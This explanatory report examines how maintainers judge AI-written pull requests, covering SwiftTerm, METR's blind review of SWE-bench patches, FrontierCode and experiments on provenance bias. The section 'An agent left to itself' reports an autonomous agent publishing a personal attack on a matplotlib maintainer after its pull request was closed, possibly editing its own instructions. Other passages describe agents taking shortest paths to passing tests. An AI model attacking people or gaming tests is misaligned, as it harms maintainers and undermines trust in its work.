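Miguel de Icaza has maintained SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, for seven years. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. The early AI fixes, he writes, were "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" that hid a symptom and left the deeper bug in place. One person had apparently had an agent attempt every open issue, and none of its fixes was worth merging. Over the past year, the AI fixes have moved to "the right ballpark".

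Here the project and the reviewer stayed the same while the models improved. The contributors changed too, as de Icaza says that people who once filed bug reports now send detailed patches. Many of them presumably could not have written a patch before, so the average contributor may well know less about the code than in the past. If the patches improved anyway, better models are the natural explanation.

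One weakness of the comparison is that many of the early fixes were never submitted. De Icaza found them by browsing other people's copies of the code, and some were probably experiments that the people who wrote them knew were bad. Somebody thought the later fixes were good enough to send. De Icaza also favours AI, and had their own AI-assisted patch refused by the Godot game engine project under its AI rules.

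De Icaza writes that many agents, despite the improvement, still have a habit of "just doing the fix", taking the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. The DataFusion patches that each added a special case for one more kind of subquery followed the same pattern.

Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza has Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.2 review it. These reviews routinely find design flaws, side effects and changes that would break programs using the library, so current models can spot these problems when asked. The contributor could have asked for such a review, though de Icaza says that some don't know how or can't afford the best models. But an agent with good judgment would look beyond the failing test without being told. The missing review is therefore partly the contributor's fault and partly the result of a poor default in the agent.

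Some contributors add nothing of their own. Those de Icaza calls "Promptsplainers" paste the maintainer's comments into a chatbot and post whatever comes back, without looking at the code. Stenberg describes the same experience as talking to a proxy for a bot. In these exchanges the maintainer is in effect judging the model alone, but the contributor hides this, so a researcher who reads the discussion later would count the replies as a person's.

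### An agent left to itself

An AI agent wrote an attack on Scott Shambaugh for closing its matplotlib pull request. The case looks like the missing test, one with no user involved, but it is uncertain who decided to write the attack.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" using OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. Scheduled reminders prompted it to check for replies. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

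Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI. The pull request, the attack and the later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But nobody can check the operator's story, and there are no logs of the exchanges between the operator and the agent. A program can write a post quickly on request, so the speed is better evidence that no person wrote the post than that no person asked for it.

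Even if the operator's account is true, the agent was following a kind of script. OpenClaw uses a file called SOUL.md to define an agent's personality. This agent's copy described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, stop hedging and push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. An agent with those instructions will sound overconfident and may well become hostile to a reviewer. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

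Other lines in the file make the model look worse. The agent was supposed to read the documentation and check the context before asking for help, and the one real rule in the file was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The agent still took an issue reserved for newcomers and then published a personal attack. It also made 52 replacements before running the tests, which nothing in the file called for. These failures of judgment can't be blamed on the known instructions.

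We can't tell which model failed, because the operator switched between several models from different companies and does not say which was running when the agent chose the issue or wrote the post. The case shows that some combination of early-2026 models and a provocative setup could go badly wrong, but not how often that would happen or whether a more sensible personality file would have prevented it.

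### How much blame each comparison can assign

| Evidence | What else could explain the faults | What it can blame on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal on its own | The prompt, or a person who didn't check | Almost nothing |
| Curl's reports in 2025 | Skilled senders also had better tools | Little |
| The change at curl and the kernel in 2026 | More skilled senders, and curl's lost bounty | A good part of the earlier slop |
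| Anthropic's scan of curl | Curl's stricter standard | Excessive length and much of the overstatement |
| The same authors with and without Claude Code | Which jobs they gave it | Long descriptions, and perhaps a slightly lower merge rate |
| SwiftTerm's patches over time | Contributors' habits, and one maintainer's impressions | Part of the early failures and of the shortest-path habit |
| The matplotlib agent | The operator's instructions | Ignoring the project's guidance, but only some of the attack |

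When maintainers refuse changes, the fault they name most often is that nobody needed the work. This is also the hardest fault to attribute to either the model or the person, because a person usually picks the task. Even the matplotlib agent had standing instructions to open pull requests. The closest evidence that the model is at fault is Stenberg's remark that AI tools tend to find bugs no user has ever run into, which are often less important for that reason, but curl had asked Anthropic to look for bugs.

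## How do AI patches fare when reviewers are not told who wrote them?

AI patches do worse in blind review than human patches that a project has already merged. In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers would have merged roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed automated tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. Hostility to AI can't easily explain the difference, because the maintainers weren't told who wrote each patch. However, the newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the closest evidence on current models comes from a benchmark in which no person reads the patches.

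Hiding the author matters because reviewers admit to treating AI's work differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people how readily they would accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed CI. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones, and 21 were more willing.

### How METR ran the review

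METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open source projects. An agent gets the description of an issue and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the benchmark then runs one set of tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and another set that already passed and should still pass.

The METR researchers, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models. METR uploaded them to private GitHub copies of each project, restored to its state at the time of the issue.

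The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each refusal and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which gave them some reason to review carefully. They knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones.

In the main analysis, the maintainers read only AI patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as refused, assuming that no patch that fails the tests is good enough to merge. This assumption is fairly safe because people had already screened the benchmark for tests that valid fixes would fail. METR also had the maintainers read 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which a good patch had failed the tests. The study's total of 296 AI patches seems to include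 these 31, since METR's numbers for the five models add up to 265.

A check of 27 issues is too small to rule out a larger problem. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change rather than every correct solution. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

### The golden baseline

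Two competent maintainers can disagree about the same patch, so some refusals reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, which it calls golden patches. The maintainers accepted 32 of them, or 68%. Most of the refused ones were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more.

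METR calls this 68% the golden baseline and divides every model's score by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. It is safest to read that figure as meaning that maintainers accept the model's patches half as often as human patches that had originally been merged.

It is tempting to read it as the share of the model's patches that are truly good, but this needs a further assumption. Suppose that a share q of the patches is good, that reviewers accept 68% of the good ones, and that they accept a share e of the bad ones by mistake. Then

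observed rate = 0.68q + e(1 − q)

If reviewers never accept a bad patch, e is 0 and an observed rate of 34% gives q = 50%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, q drops to 41%. METR has no set of patches known to be bad, so it can't estimate e, and the adjustment may overstate how good the models' patches are.

The baseline also depends on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

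### The gap between tests and maintainers

After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores. The standard error, which indicates how far chance might move the figure, was 2.7 points, so chance in the choice of patches is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR rounds the remaining 42% up when it says that roughly half of these patches would not be merged.

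The gap remains when each of the main uncertainties is considered separately. A golden baseline of 54% would shrink it to about 16 points, and one of 80% would widen it to about 29. If a tenth of the tasks had tests that wrongly failed a good patch every time, the gap would be about 14 points. It would nearly disappear only if the baseline was far too high and the tests were also that faulty.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest patches, so the high figure may reflect that person's standards rather than anything about the project.

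METR's study is good evidence that a gap existed between test scores and maintainers' scores, but poor evidence of how it was changing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too imprecise to show a trend. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction.

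A time horizon also expresses the gap. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
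| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and some estimates fall outside it. METR trusts the large difference between the last two columns but not the changes from one model to the next.

### Why maintainers refused working patches

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others for poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model.

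Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would have merged many more of its patches. They also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue, though some increase was expected because they examined 51 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now worked, and maintainers rejected them only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains came mostly from better code quality. Over about fifteen months, the typical fault in patches from Anthropic's models changed from code that didn't work to code that worked but a maintainer would want rewritten.

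GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern. It came out a few months after Claude 4 Opus and passed the tests about as often, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

When a patch passes the tests but is refused because it leaves the issue unfixed, the agent has probably misread the problem or stopped as soon as it had something that seemed to work. A refusal for poor code quality may only mean that the agent didn't know the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these quality problems, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. An agent with good judgment would also pick up many conventions from the surrounding code without a prompt.

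### How fair was the comparison?

The agents had one attempt and no feedback. The golden patches were the versions that projects finally merged, many of them presumably after a reviewer asked for changes. The study compares first drafts with finished work, so it can't show that people write better first drafts than these models did. If a maintainer had told an agent that its patch was too long, the agent might have fixed it in minutes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

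The issue descriptions may also have been incomplete. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests for each other, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the descriptions don't always match the code the project merged. A maintainer who remembers what the project wanted could reject a patch for missing something the agent had no way to know.

Some of METR's choices helped the models. It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because it had not asked the agents to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The tasks were also small. The golden patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the agents had less room to misjudge the scope of a change.

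The effect of not having CI is harder to assess. METR could not run CI on the old versions of the code, so the maintainers reviewed both human and AI patches without automated tests or style checks. They had to rely on METR's word that the patches had passed a set of tests.

A maintainer who reads several patches for the same issue might become stricter or get used to a fix that looked odd at first. METR presented the patches in waves, with at most one patch per issue in each, and found no sign that verdicts changed between waves.

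The blinding was imperfect. METR concedes that AI-written code has recognisable mistakes and patterns, so maintainers may have guessed where some patches came from. They may also have recognised golden patches, which are part of their own projects. If they marked down code that looked AI-written or accepted code because they remembered it, the results would exaggerate the gap. If 5 of the 32 accepted golden patches got through only because a maintainer recognised them, the baseline would fall to 57% and the gap to about 18 points, which is still most of the original gap.

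### What hiding the author rules out

In METR's study, maintainers could not refuse a patch because of an AI policy, a suspicious account or a label saying that an agent wrote it. They were also paid to read every patch, so a long queue gave them no reason to close one unread. Because the study removed these common reasons for closing AI-written pull requests, its refusals are much better evidence about the code than an ordinary merge rate is.

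These results cover only some of the decisions that make up judgment. The projects had already decided that each issue needed fixing, so the agent didn't have to decide whether to act. The study therefore leaves out the fault maintainers most often name in AI-written pull requests, which is that nobody needed the change. It does test whether an agent understands the problem and, to a lesser extent, whether it keeps the change clean and to the point. It reveals little about how sure the agent was or how honestly it described its work, because the maintainers assessed the patch and not a contributor's claims about it.

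The result also can't show how much attitudes to AI matter when reviewers know who wrote a patch. Maintainers might refuse even more AI patches if they were labeled as AI-written, or about the same number. Finding out requires experiments that change only the label on the same code.

### Do current models still fall short?

Current models still write working code that maintainers would not accept without changes, though it is unclear how often. The best evidence is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are deliberately short, so an agent has to work out some of what the maintainer wants.

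The developers write down in advance what a mergeable patch must do, and then tests, scripts and a language model check each resulting patch against that list. No maintainer reads the patches, so a maintainer's feelings about AI can't affect the verdict on a particular patch, although the language model may be biased.

Several of the checks concern judgment more directly than SWE-bench's tests do. One limits which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they ought to fail. If they pass, they can't detect the problem the patch is supposed to fix.

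Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score that also covers things such as style and readability. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that, in that version, an agent also scores zero if it looks up the solution on the internet.

One task from jsonschema, a C++ project, shows how a working patch can fail. The agent has to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints the word "warning" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent then has to use the function for every warning in the code. When a warning ran to several lines, the maintainer wanted every line to go through LOG_WARNING, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

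Both versions print the same text today. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Opus 4.8 missed the purpose of the new function, which was to control warnings from one place. A reviewer could have corrected this mistake with a single comment, so a score of zero for the whole patch is harsher than most reviews would be.

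In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, the highest of any model Lu and colleagues tested. Scores have risen since. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, reports 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, though the two figures may not cover the same tasks. Scores are lower on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
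|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The share of Opus 5.5's patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as its 45.5% score, because those patches can still lose points for style. If they earned 90% of the points on average, about 51% of the model's patches would be mergeable by the maintainers' criteria.

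These scores also can't be compared directly with METR's adjusted ones. That would require a golden baseline for FrontierCode, obtained by scoring the human patches that the projects originally merged by the same criteria. Many of those patches might fail. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project accepted, partly because in its checks Cognition kept finding cases that the originals had missed. Current models are therefore failing to meet a standard that real projects don't always meet. The tasks are also meant to be difficult, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary issues.

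METR's latest results are consistent with this but concern different work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

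Designing a test for AI systems is very different from fixing a bug in pytest, so these results are only indirect evidence about patches. A comparison by OpenAI is closer to everyday programming. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did less well on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and have answers that a program can check. People disagree about how to interpret that difference, and some of it may be because the employees' tasks were harder.

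## Do reviewers judge the same code differently when told AI was used?

Some do, but the size of the effect varies between experiments. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, even though the code was identical. A similar experiment with Microsoft engineers found no detectable penalty. Neither experiment involved volunteers deciding whether to merge a stranger's work, so the size of the effect in open source is unknown.

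### How a label experiment works

If maintainers merge fewer AI-written changes than human ones, they may be biased, or the AI-written changes may be worse. A label experiment rules out the second explanation by showing every reviewer the same code. Researchers randomly assign reviewers to be told either that AI wrote or helped write it, or that a person wrote it unaided. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the label must have caused the difference. Such a difference, caused by reviewers' beliefs about whether AI wrote the code, is called provenance bias. METR's blind review couldn't measure it because no patch carried a label.

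Research on gender gives some reason to expect open source reviewers to judge the same code differently when told AI was used. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GitHub by Terrell and colleagues, which found that maintainers accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was not visible, and less often when it was. The study was observational, so women who showed their gender may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

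Asking reviewers about their own bias is a poor substitute for an experiment. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every programmer looked at the author's picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

### Experiments that found a penalty

The earliest experiments with machine labels predate today's coding agents. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 60 real pull requests to 37 students while scanning their brains. Before each request, the students saw a profile presenting its author as a man, a woman or a machine. They then had 25 seconds to look at the request.

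The students were less likely to accept requests labelled as a machine's, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as small. They were also more likely to accept requests labelled as a woman's. They acknowledged their bias against machines but not their gender bias. The "machine" was an automated repair tool, so we may learn little from their reaction about how reviewers see current agents.

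Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten students six patches each from a Java charting library. The researchers attributed three to a repair tool and three to an invented person, regardless of who wrote them. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, but with only 60 verdicts, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The labels did affect where the students looked, with more effort going to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written and to the code itself when it was labelled as human-written. The students found the patches labelled as human-written more readable but rated the ones labelled as machine-written higher overall.

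Most of the evidence on disclosing AI use comes from outside programming. Schilke and Reimann (2025), whose work Butler and colleagues summarise, ran thirteen experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing. People who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading. People who look favourably on technology also trusted them less, but by a smaller margin.

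Schilke and Reimann also argue that people trust someone who admits using AI less than they trust an AI agent working alone, because shared authorship blurs who is responsible. If maintainers felt the same way, they would prefer autonomous contributions to AI-assisted ones, which is the opposite of what most projects' policies require. Trusting a contributor is also different from judging their code, since a maintainer can distrust someone and still merge their patch after checking it closely.

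Gai, Hou and Tu studied code review at the Chinese company. They had 1,026 participants review identical Python code, which they attributed to a male or female engineer who had or hadn't used AI, according to Dataconomy's *Fear of Judgment Deters Women from AI Tools* (2025). The average competence rating on an 11-point scale was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports this as a 9% drop. Ratings fell by 0.83 points for women, which implies a drop of about 0.4 for men if the groups were of equal size.

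Researchers compare results from different rating scales by dividing the difference in ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. The result, called d, was −0.31 for the whole sample. Butler and colleagues report that it was −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and −0.02 among the 41% who had.

The average penalty therefore depends heavily on who is reviewing. If the same two figures held in a workforce where 98% used AI, the average would shrink to about −0.03. However, AI use was not randomly assigned. People who already thought well of AI were probably quicker to adopt it, so persuading the others to use it might not remove their bias.

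### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

In October and November 2025, Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three of the pieces contained planted bugs. For each review, the researchers varied whether the code's fictional author was a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a much more senior Principal engineer. They also varied whether the commit message ended by stating that AI had assisted with the code or that it had not.

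The statement about AI changed ratings of the author's competence by an estimated −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. This interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

This interval includes zero, so the experiment didn't detect a penalty. It also includes penalties of up to 0.13, so it doesn't rule one out. Gai and colleagues' penalty would be about 0.28 on the same scale, well outside the interval. Butler and colleagues also detected no effect on ratings of the code, the number of comments or willingness to recommend hiring the author.

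A penalty of 0.13 standard deviations could still matter if it applied to merge decisions. Suppose reviewers accept the half of patches they rate highest, and their ratings follow a bell curve. If an AI label lowered every rating by that much, the acceptance rate would fall from 50% to about 45%.

The author's job title did affect the ratings. Reviewers rated Principal engineers 0.178 standard deviations more competent than Level 1 engineers and rated their code 0.148 standard deviations better, though the code was the same. Senior and junior reviewers showed similar biases. An earlier experiment with university students found no effect of seniority on ratings of code quality, perhaps because students have less experience of company hierarchies.

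Butler and colleagues used the seniority result to interpret ordinary review records. A study of more than two million code reviews at Google had found that senior engineers' odds of meeting strong resistance were 0.38 times those of junior engineers. A standard formula converts this ratio to standard deviations:

d = ln(0.38) × √3 / π ≈ −0.53

By this estimate, bias explains about a third of the difference at Google (0.178 divided by 0.53), and the rest may reflect real differences in the work. The researchers treat the figure as an order of magnitude because a competence rating differs from resistance to a change. A similar calculation could estimate how much of a gap in merge rates is due to provenance bias, but it would require a label experiment on comparable reviewers.

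### Did the engineers notice the label?

The AI label might have carried no penalty because many engineers overlooked it. The code author's job title appeared with a name and photo in a header that stayed on screen, while the AI statement was one sentence in the commit message. If fewer people noticed that sentence, comparing the two effects exaggerates the importance of seniority.

The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed the AI label. Instead, they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI, and found them in 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled reviews and 7 of 236 on the others. Some engineers clearly noticed the label, but the comments don't show how many.

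If half the engineers noticed the sentence and it had no effect on the rest, the interval for those who noticed would be twice as wide, from about −0.26 to +0.12. That would still exclude a penalty as large as Gai and colleagues found, but the interval would include it if fewer than about 46% had noticed. A higher share is plausible because the sentence took up much of a short message.

A more prominent label does change how people read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written before AI coding tools became common. The researchers highlighted some passages and credited them to a fictional AI tool, giving a date and a prompt. Participants looked longer at the same passage when it had the label. The label added 5 seconds to the usual time of about 15 seconds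 for a six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time for a more complex passage of 25 lines.

Participants may have spent some of the extra time using the prompt included in the label, rather than because they were suspicious of the code. Fourteen of them used the prompt, for example to check whether the code matched it. The distance participants' eyes jumped between points, a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Khojah and colleagues analysed attention rather than approval, so participants may have looked longer and still reached the same verdict.

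*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured the verdicts of 385 participants, who accepted or rejected a proposed revision labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complex code made people more likely to accept a faulty revision. With about 190 people per label, a simple comparison of acceptance rates could miss a difference of up to about ten percentage points.

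### Would volunteers react like company engineers?

Volunteers may well react more strongly than Microsoft's engineers to being told that AI was used. Of the engineers in the experiment, 97.8% had used AI to generate code, and they were very comfortable with colleagues and managers knowing it. Many open source maintainers use AI too, but others work on projects that ban it.

The engineers also had reasons not to appear hostile to AI. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, most of the researchers work there, and participants emailed their results to the study's coordinator. The random labels made it harder to deliberately hide any hostility, but anyone who noticed the sentence could have tried to ignore it.

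The reviewers' situation also differed from a maintainer's. The label described a named engineer who had used AI as an assistant, so a person remained responsible for the code. Maintainers often get work from strangers who may not understand it or may never reply. The reviewers also would not have to maintain the code they approved, whereas a volunteer who merges a bad patch may spend a weekend repairing it.

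In open source, an AI label may have its largest effect before anyone reads the code. A maintainer can close a labelled pull request unread or leave it until last. These experiments couldn't detect either response, because every participant had to review the code they were given.

### What reviewers say they would do

Two papers published in October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and the paper by Rahman and colleagues, report on people closer to open source. Both have the same authors and cover 239 people from 31 countries, so they apparently draw on one survey and don't confirm each other independently. The researchers recruited some participants from among reviewers in the AIDev dataset and developers on Apache and other established projects.

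Most respondents were less willing to accept an AI-generated refactor than one written by a human, even when it had passed CI. The same question covered other kinds of change, and the table shows the share of respondents who were likely or very likely to accept each kind without asking for more explanation.

| Change that has passed CI | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
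| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Few respondents would accept the changes at the bottom of the table from anyone without an explanation. That left little room for a drop, so the small gaps there don't mean that AI made little difference.

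Rahman and colleagues report similar caution. Before inspecting the code, 52.7% of respondents had high or very high trust in a person's pull request, compared with 15.5% for an AI-generated one. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 19.4% would block a person's change until the doubt was resolved, while 43.9% would block an AI-generated one. However, about a third trusted AI-generated work at least as much as human work.

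These differences probably overstate the effect of authorship. The human version of each question always came first, on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers wanted a comparison. For willingness to accept, the AI version also asked about additional human explanation, which may have reminded people that they wanted some. The researchers therefore call those gaps upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. Respondents may also have pictured different code for the two versions, such as a tidy patch from a colleague and a sprawling one from a stranger.

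The upper bound applies to what people said in the survey, not to what maintainers do, because someone who is unaware of a bias won't report it. Asking for an explanation is also much milder than refusing a change, and only 12.6% of respondents said they would close newcomers' pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output.

### Can reviewers recognise AI code without a label?

Reviewers can't reliably recognise AI code from a short extract. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't do so reliably without help. Rahman and colleagues describe what is apparently the same study, by Tang and colleagues, and report that developers checked generated code differently when they knew its origin. Some developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling AI-generated code from code they had written by hand.

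A pull request offers more clues than the code alone, including the description, the account's history and the replies to comments. Maintainers who reject a change because it "looks AI to me" may be relying more on those clues than on the code. Their guesses could be better than the laboratory results suggest, but nobody knows how often they are right.

If maintainers can't reliably detect AI, their bias against it will affect contributors unevenly. A contributor who discloses AI use faces the full bias, while one who hides it and writes a plausible description may avoid it. The bias can also affect someone who used no AI but whose prose sounds machine-written. Because it depends on what the reviewer believes, a researcher who sorts pull requests by who really wrote them will miss some of it.

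### Prejudice or a reasonable expectation?

A reviewer who is stricter with AI-labelled code isn't necessarily prejudiced, because the label may carry information. Suppose that 70% of the human-written patches a project receives are good, but only 40% of the AI-written ones. A quick read passes 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones. A good patch is then three times as likely to pass as a bad one, so

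odds that a patch is good after passing = odds before × 3

The odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1 (a probability of 88%) for a human patch, and from 2:3 to 2:1 (67%) for an AI patch. A maintainer who merges only when at least 80% sure would merge the human patch and hold back the AI one, even if the two were identical. If the AI patch also passed a second, independent check of the same quality, its odds would reach 6:1 (86%), and the maintainer would merge it.

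This maintainer applies the same standard to both patches but starts with different expectations. A prejudiced maintainer would have expectations that the facts don't support, or would keep refusing the less trusted patch after further checks had given equal reason to trust it.

A score based on merge decisions is less reliable in both cases, because identical patches get different results. Reviewers would still be suspicious of an agent whose patches are as good as people's, because weaker agents have submitted bad ones. If nobody has time for the second check, the agent's good patch may go unmerged and count as a failure.

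In some respects, the survey answers fit a reasonable expectation. The gap was widest for refactors, where passing CI is weak evidence because the tests may not cover all the behaviour that should stay the same. Respondents' most common reason for finding AI-generated changes harder to approve was missing knowledge of the project. One game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code had a reason for it, but didn't assume this of AI. Rahman and colleagues accept that an unwarranted prior belief may also contribute.

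It is hard to tell whether reviewers are right to expect less of code made with AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that some studies find lower acceptance rates for agents' pull requests than for people's, while others find higher rates for Claude and Codex. Lower acceptance rates wouldn't justify the expectation anyway, because they may partly reflect reviewers' bias. METR's blind review supports lower expectations for models from 2024 and 2025, but maintainers who still rely on their experience with those models may be too harsh on current agents. Quality can change quickly: at curl, AI-assisted security reports went from mostly bad to mostly good within months.

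An experiment that changes only the label can't show whether reviewers rate AI-labelled code lower because they expect it to be worse or because they are prejudiced, since both motives lower the rating for the same code. Rahman and colleagues suggest comparing labels alone with labels that come with evidence about the change. If good evidence removed the difference in ratings, reviewers were probably acting on an expectation, but if the difference remained, it would look more like prejudice.

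### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The experiments on code review differ in what the reviewers judged as well as in who they were.

| Study | Reviewers | What was measured | Effect of the AI or machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Acceptance | Lower |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Acceptance | None detected |
| Gai and colleagues | 1,026 participants at a Chinese company | Author's competence | 9% lower |
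| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | 385 participants | Acceptance of a revision | None detected |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Attention | Longer reading |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Ratings of code and author | None detected |

None of these studies assigned labels at random to real pull requests and recorded whether volunteer maintainers merged them. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight related studies, and none of those did so either. The research on gender comes closest to real merge decisions, but it relied on what people chose to show in their profiles.

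The labels in these studies also don't fully match what a maintainer may face today, such as a whole pull request from an autonomous agent or a commit that credits a named tool as co-author. Huang and Bertram tested patches from a machine working alone, but before current agents existed. Gai and Butler tested people who had used AI as an assistant. Butler and colleagues point out that their disclosure sentence predates the standard co-author lines that coding agents now add, and that reviewers may react to those lines differently.

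## How do attitudes to AI distort merge rates?

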